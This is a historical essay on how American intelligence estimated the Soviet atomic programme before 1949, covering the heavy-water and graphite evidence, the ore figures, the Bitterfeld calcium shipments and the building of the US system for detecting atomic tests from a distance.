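The first inference was sound, and even generous to the Soviet Union. OK-180, the Soviet heavy-water production reactor, did not start until October 1951, so a programme that depended on it could not have tested a bomb by mid-1951. But heavy water was the Soviet project's second route. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* recounts that Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, told Stalin in 1946 that they had chosen graphite because it was quicker. Reactor A, which had more than a thousand tons of graphite in its core, had been in service for about a year by July 1949.

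The committee could have learned from American experience not to infer too much from the heavy water. In 1942 Glenn Seaborg, the chemist who helped discover plutonium, had described a heavy-water reactor in his journal as "the best second line of defense". A country might develop heavy water as a backup while building its first reactor with graphite, so proof that it was working on heavy water was not evidence against a graphite reactor.

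The absence of rumours about graphite probably reflected where American intelligence got its information more than what the Soviet Union was making. Much of that information came from German scientists' letters, people who had been interviewed for Soviet jobs and factories in East Germany. The wartime German project had given up on graphite, and the German groups that the analysts had traced were working on uranium metal, isotope separation and heavy water. Soviet engineers could easily have run a graphite programme without these sources knowing about it.

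Even visible plants were hard to interpret. In 1949 a returning prisoner told American interrogators about a rumoured atomic energy plant at Chirchik, near Tashkent. He described a site over two miles long, with six large brick buildings inside a guarded electric fence thirty feet high. The Wilson Center identifies it as a heavy-water plant.

The committee also had reports of a newly completed chemical extraction plant, which pointed towards an early bomb because it looked like a plant for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel. Arneson cautioned that the analysts might have misread the evidence, or that the Soviet Union might have built the plant before it had anything to extract, as the Americans had done during the war. Both explanations were reasonable, but the American precedent was not very reassuring, because the Americans had tested a bomb within ten months of starting their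 first production reactor. The Soviet Union certainly had a working separation process by then, since the bomb it tested eight weeks later contained plutonium. It is unclear whether the reports referred to the plant that separated it.

### Whether ore could limit the date of the first bomb

The committee's own figures show that a shortage of ore could hardly have delayed a first bomb until 1953. Reactor A held 120 to 130 tons of uranium metal. The most probable stock of 1,325 tons of oxide would yield about 1,130 tons of metal, enough to fill the reactor nine times, and the maximum stock would fill it about fifteen times. If the committee was counting in American short tons, these figures fall to about eight and thirteen. Even if processing had lost half the uranium, enough would have remained for at least four loads.

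The first bomb also did not depend on continued supplies from Saxony and Czechoslovakia. By the committee's figures, Soviet mines alone produced enough for 85 to 130 tons of metal a year. At that rate they could have filled Reactor A in roughly 12 to 18 months, before any processing losses. A heavy-water reactor like OK-180, with its 15 tons of uranium, needed less than two weeks of total output from all sources. The committee named a limiting factor in only one case, and it was heavy water.

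The same was true in June 1947. The 514 tons of oxide then thought to be available would have made about 437 tons of metal, more than three loads for Reactor A. Yet the analysts wrote that Soviet ore could not support the two reactors that reports of calcium production seemed to indicate, which had a combined power of 500 megawatts. They were presumably thinking of the supply needed to keep them running. In mid-1949, estimators assumed that two reactors of Hanford's type would consume about 500 tons a year. At that rate, the stock and reserves together would have lasted four or five years.

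Uranium mattered much more to the size of the later arsenal. If each ton yielded 200 to 400 grams of plutonium, for example, 2,500 tons would give 500 to 1,000 kilograms, enough for roughly 80 to 165 bombs at 6 kilograms each. Halving either the uranium or the plutonium yield per ton would halve the number of bombs. For its 1957 forecast, the committee assumed the Soviet Union would extract twice as much plutonium from each ton as the Americans had done so far, by leaving the fuel in the reactor longer. The Americans had just recalculated the risks and adopted this practice themselves. Arneson thought the shortage of uranium would make the Soviet Union more willing to take the risk, and warned that if it did not, the maximum stockpile could be as little as half the forecast.

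Uranium did limit the Soviet programme at one point, since Reactor A's first load reportedly took all that the country had. A forecaster who knew this could have estimated the date of the first test from the ore supply, but the American analysts credited the Soviet Union with several times the uranium it needed. They treated the ore shortage as a general reason to expect slow progress and did not use it in any calculation that led to 1953.

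The estimate had become less precise by the time it reached AFOAT-1. Northrup and Rock describe a chart left in the office's data analysis centre in Washington after a briefing on 2 September 1949. It gave 1951 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet test and 1953 as the most likely, but omitted the mid-1950 date that the committee had kept. The first report of radioactive debris reached the centre the next evening. Steury treats the 24 August report as the last to contain the mid-1953 forecast, but Burr found the forecast again in an ORE paper of 20 September, three weeks after the test.

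## The calcium shipments from Bitterfeld, 1946–1949

Informants in East Germany described a chemical order that pointed to a much larger uranium programme than the ore estimates allowed. In December 1946 a chemical engineer came forward in Berlin and said that the huge former I. G. Farben chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone, had within the past few weeks started making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day. He said trucks took it to Berlin every afternoon in boxes labelled for Zaporozhe, a city on the Dnieper. Lowenhaupt, who was then in the Manhattan Project's foreign intelligence section, recalls that this was the lead the section had been waiting for.

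The engineer mistakenly thought that calcium was a "slowing agent" in the making of atomic explosive. The analysts knew that it was used to make uranium metal. During the war the Auer company had made uranium metal at Oranienburg, north of Berlin, for the German atomic project, using calcium to strip the oxygen from uranium oxide. The analysts had read Allied technical reports on the Auer plant and examined some of its uranium, two-inch cubes full of oxides and voids. They also knew that Nikolaus Riehl of Auer had gone to the Soviet Union with his research team.

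### Ruling out civilian uses

By mid-January 1947 the section had confirmed the report and learned that the Soviet authorities required 30 tons of calcium a month. The plant had to distil the metal by boiling it in a vacuum and condensing the vapour apart from the impurities.

The order was for 30 tons a month, and the plant probably took some time to reach that rate. The engineer's figure of 500 kilograms a day comes to about 15 tons a month, and in 1947 shortages of heat-resistant steel and vacuum pumps were holding up distillation. Steury treats the 30 tons as actual shipments and compares them with total American output of 3 to 5 tons a year. But according to Lowenhaupt, the American figure covered only non-atomic uses. In 1948 Union Carbide, one of the two American producers, was selling most of its calcium, and all of its high-purity calcium, to the Atomic Energy Commission. The comparison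 therefore shows how little calcium American civilian industry needed, but it can't be used to compare the Soviet and American atomic programmes.

German industry had used more calcium during the war. Bitterfeld had made about 5 tons a month of 95% pure calcium, which Osram and Philips used to remove the last oxygen and nitrogen from radio tubes, and some 20 tons a month of calcium alloys for railway bearings. The German navy and air force had also bought calcium hydride to inflate balloons. A large monthly tonnage alone might therefore have had an innocent explanation. The demand for distillation was much harder to explain, because none of these customers had needed such pure metal. British analysts surveyed civilian uses in Britain and on the Continent and found nothing to account for the order.

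The purity requirements also suggested that the calcium was meant for atomic work. The Soviet specification allowed less than one part per million of boron or cadmium, both of which absorb neutrons strongly. In mid-1947 an engineer who had moved to the British zone sold the Americans his research papers on calcium distillation, and samples of the metal reached Frank Spedding, the metallurgist who had explained the American process to the section. By late 1947 Spedding had found the distilled calcium quite adequate by American atomic standards.

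### Finding Riehl's group

The analysts still needed to know where the calcium was going. Riehl was the obvious person to look for, because the Soviet Union had little experience in making uranium metal. *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov, 2000) reports that the country made its first kilogram only in the autumn of 1944. In the spring of 1945, Soviet search teams followed the army into Austria and Germany, looking for equipment, documents and people. Nearly 40 Soviet atomic scientists took part, when the country's only atomic laboratory had fewer than 100 staff. A team in Vienna identified Auer as a likely producer of uranium metal, and later searches in Germany showed that it was the main one.

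British intelligence reported in June 1945 that Riehl had left for the Soviet Union with six co-workers. By the end of that year, according to Lowenhaupt, it was clear that the Soviets were organizing well over a hundred German technicians into groups around a few leading scientists for atomic work. Western intelligence knew many of their names and specialities, but not where the groups were or what each was doing.

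Letters home helped answer both questions. The scientists normally wrote from a cover address, Post Box 1037P in Moscow, which at least showed that they belonged to the same organisation. But Riehl's former secretary mentioned to an agent that his last letter, of 7 October 1946, was postmarked Elektrostal, a steel town about 60 kilometres east of Moscow.

Adolf Krebs, the German physicist who had fled west after Riehl interviewed him at Elektrostal for a job, gave the same location. Soviet officials had flown him to Moscow without his consent. Krebs reported that Riehl was "segregating uranium on a production scale" with a new process that used electric furnaces. When the analysts searched their files for Elektrostal, they found a British report that three carloads of uranium ore had gone there from the Joachimsthal mines in Czechoslovakia.

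The best evidence came from an agent at Bitterfeld with access to the firm's records. He brought out freight papers showing that three rail cars of metallic calcium had left on 26 July 1947 for Elektrostal, addressed to Post Box 3. Riehl's presence there could have been explained by a research laboratory alone, but carloads of both ore and calcium indicated a factory. Lowenhaupt writes that these shipments forced the conclusion that the Soviet Union was at least trying to build a large plutonium reactor.

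Analysts could learn much more from letters about where people were than about what they had achieved. In 1951 British analysts used letters to find the group of Hans Born, a German specialist in the effects of radiation. Censors had left little in the group's letters except descriptions of scenery and weather. The analysts mapped all the areas of the Soviet Union that had had the weather described on a given day, then overlaid about a dozen of these maps. Only one stretch of the Urals fitted them all. They then used railway timetables to match a journey that one letter-writer had described, which led them to the area around Kyshtym, where Reactor A had already been running for three years.

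After Krebs and three other scientists returned from job interviews and defected in early 1947, the Soviet authorities also became more careful, and East Germans heard nothing more about the atomic groups. Hans Kerschbaum, a German who had once gone to Elektrostal for an interview, was the only new informant who could describe it until mid-1950. He confirmed that Riehl was using calcium and thought the starting material was uranium fluoride.

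How much Riehl's group had helped became clear only after the Germans came home. *CIA Debriefed Soviet H-Bomb Eye-Witness in 1957* (Burr, 2018) describes a CIA study which concluded that the German scientists had hastened the success of the uranium metal programme. The study drew entirely on the accounts of returned scientists and technicians, who may have overrated their own work. But Oleynikov, who also used Soviet records, similarly thinks that the Germans certainly speeded up the work, though the Soviet Union could have built a bomb without them.

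### How much uranium the calcium could make

Calcium reacts with uranium oxide and uranium fluoride as follows:

UO₂ + 2Ca → U + 2CaO

UF₄ + 2Ca → U + 2CaF₂

Both reactions need two atoms of calcium for each atom of uranium. A calcium atom has a relative mass of about 40 and a uranium atom about 238, so 80 tons of calcium can yield at most 238 tons of uranium. Thirty tons of calcium can therefore yield at most 30 × 238/80, or about 89, tons of uranium.

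Lowenhaupt gives 60 tons, a ratio of two tons of uranium to one of calcium. In theory 60 tons of uranium would need only 20 tons of calcium, so the analysts were allowing another 10 tons for losses and for the excess that helps the reaction go to completion. They used similar ratios elsewhere:

| Distilled calcium | Theoretical maximum of uranium metal | Analysts' figure |
|---|---|---|
| 30 tons a month, the Soviet order | 89 tons a month | 60 tons a month |
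| 25 tons a month, a distillation plant designed for the Soviet Union | 74 tons a month | 50–60 tons a month |
| 680 tons, the estimated stock in mid-1949 | 2,020 tons | 1,500 tons |

Sixty tons a month would have filled Reactor A, which held 120 to 130 tons, in little more than two months. Over a year it comes to 720 tons, close to the 700 tons that analysts later allowed for the initial load and first year's consumption of two Hanford-type reactors. This may be how they concluded from the calcium that the Soviet Union was planning two large reactors.

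### The summary of June 1947

The calcium and ore figures could not both be good guides to the Soviet programme. At 60 tons of uranium metal a month, the 514 tons of uranium oxide that analysts credited to the Soviet Union would have lasted a little over seven months. Even if miners had recovered all of the estimated reserves, a further 2,200 tons, the supply would have run out in less than four years.

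The section had to reconcile these figures in its summary report of 1 June 1947. It granted that the calcium seemed to indicate two large reactors, but stressed that the ore could not support them. The analysts added that, according to their best information, the programme was going badly. They based their worst-case date, January 1950, on a small pilot reactor rather than the two large ones.

The mismatch had at least two possible explanations. Either Soviet planners had ordered far more calcium than they could use, or they had more uranium than the Americans thought. Nothing in the summary suggests that the analysts considered the second explanation. Yet the people who placed the order presumably knew roughly how much ore they had or could expect, while the American figure came mostly from prewar geological surveys. The order was therefore evidence about the ore supply as well as Soviet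 ambitions, and the analysts should have raised their ore estimate, or at least widened its range.

Lowenhaupt made much the same criticism in 1973. He wrote that nobody had considered that the Soviet planners might have full engineering information and that the American ore estimate might be too low, and he called this "hubris". He knew the outcome by then, but he was criticising a group he had belonged to.

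Burr notes that Oleynikov stresses the value of the 300 tons of German uranium that the Soviet Union seized at the end of the war. If this was oxide, it would have made about 250 tons of metal, roughly two loads for Reactor A. Lowenhaupt does not break down the 514 tons, so it is unclear whether the analysts had counted the German uranium.

The analysts pursued the calcium in great detail, and in 1948 and 1949 they used each new collection of data in their estimates as soon as it was ready, so Steury is a little unfair to find it incredible in retrospect that they paid so little attention to Bitterfeld. Their mistake was to rely on the ore figure when the calcium data conflicted with it. According to Lowenhaupt, they used photographic reports from 1943 to locate and measure the calcium buildings. Steury says that wartime aerial photographs also confirmed the plant's production figures, but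 photographs from 1943 could not have confirmed how much it was making in 1947.

Most of what is known about the affair comes from Lowenhaupt's two articles. Steury found that their source material was not available, so it is hard to check how strongly anyone argued for the calcium figure at the time.

### Reasons for caution

In June 1947 the analysts had some good reasons not to take the order at face value. They could infer from it how much metal Soviet planners wanted, but not when they would have it or whether they could build a reactor to use it. Bitterfeld was also under Soviet control, so ordering too much would have cost Moscow relatively little. And the analysts did not yet have the strongest evidence. The freight papers date from eight weeks after the summary, and Spedding's analysis came later still. This last reason was weaker by the time of the December 1947 estimate, which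 called a bomb before 1953 doubtful.

The known ore traffic also suggested a smaller operation. The British had learned in 1946 that one ten-ton car of ore was leaving Joachimsthal for Elektrostal every ten days, or about 30 tons a month. Making 60 tons of metal takes about 71 tons of pure uranium oxide, so these deliveries would have met less than half the requirement even if the ore had been pure oxide. Ore from other mines may have reached Elektrostal undetected, but the analysts could not assume that it had.

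Many of the reported destinations for the calcium and its equipment were wrong or yielded nothing useful. The engineer's original report named Zaporozhe, which turned out to be where the Soviet authorities were sending cells from Bitterfeld's magnesium plant. Other reports mentioned air shipments to Leningrad, an electrolysis plant at Magnitogorsk, and a distillation plant at Kiev, Dzerzhinsk or "Samarov". Lowenhaupt admits that the section was "lucky—or wise" to settle on Elektrostal.

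The analysts also mistakenly dismissed a useful report. In January 1948 the British placed the deported calcium experts at "Sverdlov near Gorki". Commander Eric Welsh, who ran British atomic intelligence, scorned the report because no such town existed. Years later Lowenhaupt looked up the name and found an explosives plant called Sverdlov in Dzerzhinsk, just west of Gorki. It stood next to a chemical works that made chlorine, which a calcium plant would need.

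Magnesium caused more confusion. American plants used it in place of calcium, so the analysts spent a good deal of time looking for signs of a Soviet switch. The CIA's *Planned Production of Magnesium at Bitterfeld* (1948) describes a Soviet plan to make 300 tons of pure magnesium a month in a part of the plant that had previously made calcium. The quantity suggests that this was not the expected switch, because by the same chemistry 300 tons of magnesium could free nearly 1,500 tons of uranium a month, far more than any atomic programme of the time could use. Lowenhaupt calls the search a red herring of the analysts' own making.

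The analysts were also right to doubt that the Soviet Union would soon have 500 megawatts of reactors. It started with one 100-megawatt reactor in June 1948. According to Lowenhaupt, though, further reactors raised the total to perhaps 700 or 800 megawatts by the mid-1950s, so the calcium order overstated the programme's immediate size but, if anything, understated its later growth. The plans that Bitterfeld drew up for a calcium chloride plant in the Soviet Union allowed for doubling the plant's capacity. This was a clue to the later expansion, but Lowenhaupt says that none of the analysts saw its importance in 1949.

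### What the specifications revealed

Although the tonnage of calcium gave no date, changes in the Soviet specifications did offer a clue to one. The analysts put the orders in sequence:

- In April 1946 the plant received orders to expand to 30 tons a month, with more or less normal standards of purity.
- In October the Soviet authorities decided to build a large distillation plant at Bitterfeld, and raw calcium began to go to Moscow by air.
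- In November they issued limits on impurities based simply on how strongly each one absorbs neutrons in theory.
- In February 1947 they replaced these with more realistic limits.
- In March they ordered engineering plans for calcium plants in the Soviet Union.

The February change suggested that Soviet physicists had learned something from experiment. The analysts guessed that the physicists had been testing an exponential pile, a partial reactor model too small to sustain a chain reaction. In fact the Soviet reactor F-1 had started up on 25 December, and Lowenhaupt believes this led to the realistic limits in February. The analysts dated the first pilot reactor to mid- to late 1947, at least six months too late.

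The specifications also contained a clue to the type of reactor, since the calcium was pure enough for a graphite reactor and purer than a heavy-water reactor needed. Lowenhaupt finds it odd that nobody concluded that the first Soviet reactor must use graphite. Once the Americans had learned to make very pure uranium, they used it in their heavy-water research reactor too, and he supposes this led the analysts to assume that the Soviet Union might do the same.

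The purity was therefore suggestive but not conclusive evidence for a graphite reactor. But distillation limited output at Bitterfeld, so a programme planning to use only heavy water would have had good reason to relax its standards and take more calcium. The Soviet authorities kept the strict limits. By July 1949, when the Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee remarked on the lack of rumours about graphite, the calcium specifications had been evidence for a graphite reactor for more than two years.

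### A sabotage plan and the last estimate

From mid-1947, Welsh's agent at Bitterfeld supplied monthly shipping figures, box by box, along with chemical analyses and the latest Soviet requirements. Lowenhaupt thinks by 1948 the British and Americans knew as much about the technical side of the calcium operation as the Soviet authorities did.

They were confident enough in the connection to plan sabotage. In the spring of 1948 Welsh suggested adding boron to the calcium so that it would contaminate the uranium and stop the reactor. Enough ordinary boron to do this might have shown up in the plant's routine chemical tests, because only about 20% of it is boron-10, the isotope that absorbs neutrons. The Manhattan Project had made a secret supply that was nearly 90% boron-10. This would absorb about four and a half times as many neutrons per gram, so much less would be needed. The Atomic Energy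 Commission quietly supplied the material to the British for an operation named Spanner.

Distillation at Bitterfeld then stopped from July 1948 until August 1949. The calcium would now be distilled elsewhere after the boron was added, so the agent would have had to add more boron for enough to remain. He refused because he feared discovery. By the time distillation at Bitterfeld resumed, the Soviet Union was about to test its first bomb.

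The analysts took the halt in production at Bitterfeld to mean that a distillation plant had started up in the Soviet Union, though it could also have meant that the Soviet programme was in trouble. Lowenhaupt still thought they were right. There had been rumours of such a plant in March 1948. The 680 tons of distilled calcium that the analysts credited to the Soviet Union in mid-1949 seems to include some of the plant's output, because Bitterfeld could have distilled only about 630 tons between October 1946 and the halt, even at the full 30 tons a month.

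The analysts calculated that the Soviet Union could have made 1,500 tons of uranium metal with those 680 tons of calcium. Based on ore supplies, they estimated that 850 tons was probable and 1,320 possible. These ore figures are about a quarter lower than the committee's oxide stocks would yield if converted directly to metal, presumably because the analysts allowed for processing losses. The calcium and ore estimates were much closer than in 1947, but the calcium estimate still exceeded the higher ore figure. The analysts again deferred to the ore estimate and, for their graphite alternative, assumed one 250-megawatt reactor instead of two.

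## Building a system to detect a distant test, 1944–1949

American analysts could use freight papers and ore surveys to help guess when the Soviet Union might test a bomb, but not to confirm that it had tested one. The United States did not regularly monitor for foreign atomic explosions before 1948, although its scientists had been looking for ways to detect atomic work from a distance since the war.

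### Wartime air samples and the first American tests

In the autumn of 1944, American bombers flew low over Germany to collect air samples. Groves wanted to know whether the Germans had a production reactor, and the physicist Luis Alvarez had suggested looking for xenon-133, one of the radioactive gases that escape when a plant dissolves spent fuel. Xenon-133 has a half-life of just over five days, so it lasts long enough to drift downwind but doesn't build up in the atmosphere. Chemists found none in the samples, and Germany did not in fact have a working reactor.

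AFOAT-1 later returned to reactor gases, and by 1951 it was trying to track Soviet plutonium production by measuring krypton-85 (Burr, *Documents on the U.S. Atomic Energy Detection System*). This gas has a half-life of nearly eleven years, so it builds up, and analysts had to work out how much of it came from other countries. Until the first Soviet test, though, most American work on detection concerned explosions.

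Photographic film gave an early sign that bomb debris could travel. Gordin (2009) recounts in *To Catch a Bug* that soon after the July 1945 test in New Mexico, scientists at Eastman Kodak found stray lines and spots on batches of film. They traced the damage to radioactive strawboard packaging, which mills had made with water from Midwestern rivers hundreds of miles from the test.

In July 1946 the United States held two more tests, Operation Crossroads, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Teams tried acoustic devices, air sampling from modified B-29 bombers and other methods, but the results were unclear, according to Northrup and Rock's *The Detection of Joe 1*. Monitors thousands of miles away did pick up fallout from American tests. But as Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb* points out, they knew that a test had just taken place, an advantage that people watching for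 a Soviet test would not have.

### Vandenberg, Strauss and Eisenhower's directive

In September 1946 General Hoyt Vandenberg, head of the Central Intelligence Group, the CIA's predecessor, took up suggestions from the Army Air Forces and proposed a continuous watch on the atmosphere. He asked Groves for advice on instruments and for the Crossroads data. Groves replied at the end of December that suitable instruments were feasible but needed development, and that a military agency should run the programme. On 14 March 1947 Vandenberg asked the War and Navy Departments, the Atomic Energy Commission and the military's research board to help him set up a committee of specialists.

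Invention & Technology gives most of the credit for the detection system to Lewis Strauss, a former Wall Street banker on the Atomic Energy Commission. In an April 1947 memorandum, Strauss wrote that continuous monitoring of the upper atmosphere was perhaps the only way to discover that another nation had tested a bomb. Vandenberg had already called for his committee by then, so the memorandum cannot have started the work. Northrup and Rock leave open whether Strauss had urged Vandenberg to act before that. Strauss's clearest contribution came later that year, when the plan risked stalling.

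Vandenberg's successor, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, sent out the committee's conclusions on 30 June. In the Central Intelligence Group's *Long Range Detection of Atomic Explosions* (1947), the committee proposed to find the time and place of every large explosion on earth and to establish beyond doubt whether any was atomic. Listening stations and seismographs would locate the explosions. Aircraft and ships would collect air and water samples as close to the scene as practical, and laboratories would test them for radioactivity.

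The committee estimated that the complete network would take about two years to set up, but it wanted air sampling to begin immediately. Nobody knew enough about the air's natural radioactivity, and without that baseline an analyst could not prove that a sample came from a bomb. The early flights might also detect a test. The committee recommended the Army Air Forces for the job, although some members favoured a civilian agency.

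David Lilienthal, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, replied in July that two years was neither "acceptable or realistic". Strauss then went to James Forrestal, the Secretary of the Navy, under whom he had served during the war. In his memoirs, quoted in Invention & Technology, Strauss recalls that Forrestal could not believe nobody was keeping watch until he had made several telephone calls. Strauss warned him that if the armed services did not take on the job, the commission would have to ask Congress for money to buy planes and hire pilots, and Congress would then learn that there had been no monitoring. This is Strauss's own account, but the services did act soon afterwards.

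On 16 September 1947 Dwight Eisenhower, the Army Chief of Staff, made the Army Air Forces responsible for detecting atomic explosions anywhere in the world, including collecting and analysing the evidence. Two days later the Army Air Forces became the independent US Air Force. Northrup and Rock note that Eisenhower's directive provided no money and gave the programme no priority.

Friedman and colleagues date the start of AFOAT-1 to December 1947, but Burr dates it to August 1948. The Air Force first gave the task of detection to its Special Weapons Group, and Northrup and Rock describe AFOAT-1 as newly organised in August 1948. The earlier date may therefore refer to a detection staff that existed before the office had its final form.

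### Sound, ground waves and debris

An explosion near the ground shakes the earth, and seismographs can record the waves. But a bomb that goes off in the air passes little energy into the ground, and earthquakes produce many similar signals. An explosion also sends out pressure waves too low in pitch for people to hear, which can travel much farther than audible sound. Several microphones some distance apart can show the direction a wave came from, and bearings from two or more stations can locate the source. But wind and other noise can hide these waves, and large conventional explosions produce them too.

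Only debris could prove that an explosion was atomic. But it travelled no faster than the wind and might miss the collectors, and analysts could trace it only roughly to its origin. The 1947 committee had wanted all the detection methods because each provided different information.

Some leading scientists doubted that any of the detection methods would work. The committee had described the necessary instruments and methods as available "actually or potentially", but in December 1947 an advisory panel under Oppenheimer expressed "grave doubts" that they were. Oppenheimer believed that a bomb exploded at high altitude would leave particles too few and too small to detect. Scientists and officers who met in early March 1948 to discuss the programme agreed that only the seismic method had promise, and only for tests on the ground.

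Frederick Henriques, chief scientist of a small Boston company called Tracerlab, worked on the problem in his hotel room after the meeting. He concluded that the vapour of a bomb would condense into particles large enough to collect, even after a high-altitude burst with no soil in the fireball. The next day he showed his calculations to Edward Teller, a leading theorist of the American bomb programme, and to Roderick Spence of Los Alamos. Both thought they looked promising. Much of this story comes from an interview that Henriques gave in 1981, so it may overstate his part. The Air Force was soon able to check his prediction at the next American tests.

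### The Sandstone trials

Operation Sandstone was a series of tests at Eniwetok Atoll in the Pacific in the spring of 1948, held mainly to try out new bomb designs. The U.S. Air Force added a detection exercise called Operation Fitzwilliam, and its *Report of Operation FITZWILLIAM* gives the exercise's object as testing all available equipment and methods for detecting an atomic explosion at long range.

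Ellis Johnson, a physicist who had worked at the Naval Ordnance Laboratory during the war, directed the exercise. According to Gordin, he organised 466 air-sampling flights, totalling 4,944 hours. The Army set up more than twenty acoustic sensors, and the Air Force hung others from balloons launched as far away as Alabama. Two teams watched the moon through telescopes for the reflected flash of a bomb.

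| Method | Result at Sandstone |
|---|---|
| Seismic | No detection of Yoke, a 49-kiloton test, beyond about 800 km |
| Acoustic | Detection of Yoke at about 2,700 km and of Zebra, an 18-kiloton test, at about 1,600 km |
| Airborne filters | Detection of debris as far away as the Azores, roughly halfway round the world |

The seismic results were especially disappointing because many experts had expected the method to work. Johnson gave the seismologists only an even chance of telling a major explosion from an earthquake. The range of the acoustic sensors was also far too short. Semipalatinsk is nearly 5,000 kilometres from northern Japan, about three times the distance at which the sensors had detected Zebra, a test with about the same yield as Joe-1.

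The filter papers worked well, and so did Tracerlab's analysis of them. Under the microscope, the debris included tiny, perfectly round metal spheres, which supported Henriques's prediction that the vapour would condense. But the Sandstone bombs had gone off near the ground and their debris contained a lot of soil, so the trials did not settle Oppenheimer's doubts about a high-altitude burst. Everyone involved also knew when and where to look. Even with that knowledge, Friedman and colleagues report, many of the gamma-ray detectors in the Navy's ground network gave only marginal readings because the winds were unfavourable.

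Weather observations during Sandstone helped the Air Force decide to fly over the Pacific to intercept air moving east from the Soviet Union.

### Flights, filters and laboratories

AFOAT-1 began interim surveillance in August 1948. The military's Research and Development Board approved the plan for routine flights that October, and by the spring of 1949 the Interim Surveillance Research Net was running regularly. The 1947 committee had said that a complete network would take two years. Nearly two years later, the acoustic and seismic parts were still far from complete.

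The network borrowed much of its equipment and staff. The Air Force supplied the sampling planes, ground stations and control centre. The Coast and Geodetic Survey monitored its existing seismographs and discreetly followed reports from foreign stations. The Army Signal Corps provided acoustic data, and the Navy listened underwater and sampled rain. The Atomic Energy Commission helped with research and analysis.

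Three squadrons of B-29s were already making long weather flights over the Arctic and the North Pacific, and the Air Force fitted the planes with filter holders. From April 1949 one squadron flew two missions a day from Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska. One went to the North Pole and back, and the other went to Japan and returned the next day. Other routes extended the line south towards Guam. Northrup and Rock estimated that about 1,300 people directly or indirectly supported the network.

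Each filter measured 9 by 22 inches. Gordin describes it as a slab of activated charcoal between wire screens, but Northrup and Rock, one of whom helped run the programme, say the planes carried filter paper, as does Invention & Technology. The crew exposed each paper for about three hours, usually at around 18,000 feet (5,500 metres). To replace it, they had to depressurise the cabin, and the air outside could be as cold as −60°F (−51°C). They did not know why they were collecting the papers. One paper sampled roughly 1,000 kilometres of air at a B-29's cruising speed, so a high reading showed only that the plane had met radioactive dust somewhere along that stretch.

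After each flight, technicians checked the papers with a Geiger counter and sent suspicious ones to Tracerlab's laboratory in Berkeley, California. The company employed many Manhattan Project veterans, but it had won the contract partly by chance. In late January 1948, one of its engineers heard while repairing equipment at the Signal Corps laboratory in New Jersey that the Army was about to buy many radiation instruments. Henriques and the sales manager hurried there, worked out what the instruments were for, and offered to supply people to run them. By February Tracerlab was AFOAT-1's main contractor for analysing fission products, and Spence's group at Los Alamos helped it improve its methods. Its chemists dissolved each paper, separated the radioactive elements and estimated when each element had formed. If the dates agreed, the elements had probably come from a single explosion.

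### The alarm threshold and 111 earlier alerts

Ordinary air is slightly radioactive, mainly because radon gas seeps out of the soil and decays into atoms that stick to dust. Filters that catch bomb debris also collect this dust. Most of these atoms decay within hours, so a technician can measure a filter again later to see whether its radioactivity has dropped, but some natural radioactivity lasts longer.

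After Sandstone, AFOAT-1 set the alarm threshold at 100 counts per minute for papers from planes and 300 for papers from ground stations. The higher ground threshold presumably allowed for the extra radon near the soil. A lower threshold would detect thinner clouds but produce more false alarms and more work for Tracerlab. With a year's experience of ordinary readings, AFOAT-1 cut the threshold for planes to 50 on 1 August 1949. The first paper to catch debris from Joe-1 registered 85 counts per minute, which would not have triggered an alert in July, although a second paper from the same plane exceeded both the old and new thresholds.

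There had been 111 alerts before that one, or about two a week if the numbering began with interim surveillance in August 1948. Staff treated each alert as a possible Soviet test until they could explain it by a volcanic eruption, an earthquake or a normal variation in background radioactivity. Burr and Invention & Technology attribute all 111 to natural causes, but Northrup and Rock also mention a man-made cause. Some B-29s had flown close to the explosions at Eniwetok and still carried contamination, which made later flights look as if they had met a radioactive cloud. Once AFOAT-1 discovered this, it could discount readings from those planes.

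The false alarms also gave Tracerlab's chemists repeated practice at the same procedure, and they became better at it. But so many false alarms could have made staff slower to believe a real one, especially when the official forecast put the most probable date of a test four years away.

### Project Rainbarrel

The Naval Research Laboratory in Washington started work on detection in the spring of 1947. Its scientists considered sonic and seismic methods unpromising and concentrated on radioactivity. They built gamma-ray detectors from seven steel-shelled Geiger counters, each about 60 centimetres long. A cosmic-ray particle often passes through two counters at once, while a gamma ray usually sets off only one. The circuit therefore discarded simultaneous pulses, which greatly reduced the background.

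About 75 of these units were running before Sandstone, from Panama to the Aleutian Islands and east to Bermuda. To keep the secret, some physicists ran the equipment at home. Victor Neher of Caltech put a 400-pound detector in his attic, and the editor of *The Physical Review* had one in his back yard. In September 1948 the Navy cut the network back to its own stations, where operators paid closer attention to the instruments. Friedman and colleagues later thought most of the abandoned American stations would have detected Joe-1.

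The idea of using rain came in early 1948, when the physicists noticed that readings from a detector on the laboratory's roof rose when it rained. They put a tray two inches deep over the counters, and the count went up as the tray filled. The chemist Luther Lockhart borrowed a technique from Washington's waterworks to concentrate the radioactive dust in rainwater. The waterworks added aluminium sulphate to make suspended dirt clump together and sink.

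Lockhart tried the method in June 1948 in the Virgin Islands, where people stored rainwater in concrete cisterns. He treated 2,500 gallons and brought home five gallons of sludge, or floc. Chemists found yttrium-91, cerium-141 and cerium-144 in it, in the proportions they expected from Sandstone. Lockhart and a colleague, Irving Blifford, wrote a report on the work, but the authorities classified it Top Secret and neither man had a high enough clearance to read it.

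The next step was to find a suitable roof. When the laboratory's cleaners scrubbed one of its existing roofs, chemists found a high level of fission products in the next rain. The roof had absorbed debris from American tests and was releasing a little with every shower. The Navy therefore bought new aluminium roofs for Washington and for Kodiak, Alaska. The system worked as follows:

1. Rain ran off a 1,000-square-foot roof into clean gutters and then into a tank. An inch of rain would yield about 620 gallons.
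2. If nearby air filters showed unusual radioactivity, the operators added aluminium sulphate to the water. At the waterworks' rate of 0.2 grams per gallon, a 500-gallon tank needed only about 100 grams.
3. The aluminium formed a fluffy solid that trapped the fine particles and settled to the bottom. The operators drew off the clear water and kept the floc.
4. Planes took floc from Kodiak to Washington, where chemists separated the fission products and physicists measured their radioactivity and half-lives.

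If a radioactive cloud passed over Kodiak without rain, the staff could mop the dry dust off the roof instead. Project Rainbarrel was ready by April 1949 and found no fission products in samples from Kodiak between then and August. In mid-August AFOAT-1 sent the Navy an alert, but the Navy's instruments detected no bomb debris, and the alarm proved false.

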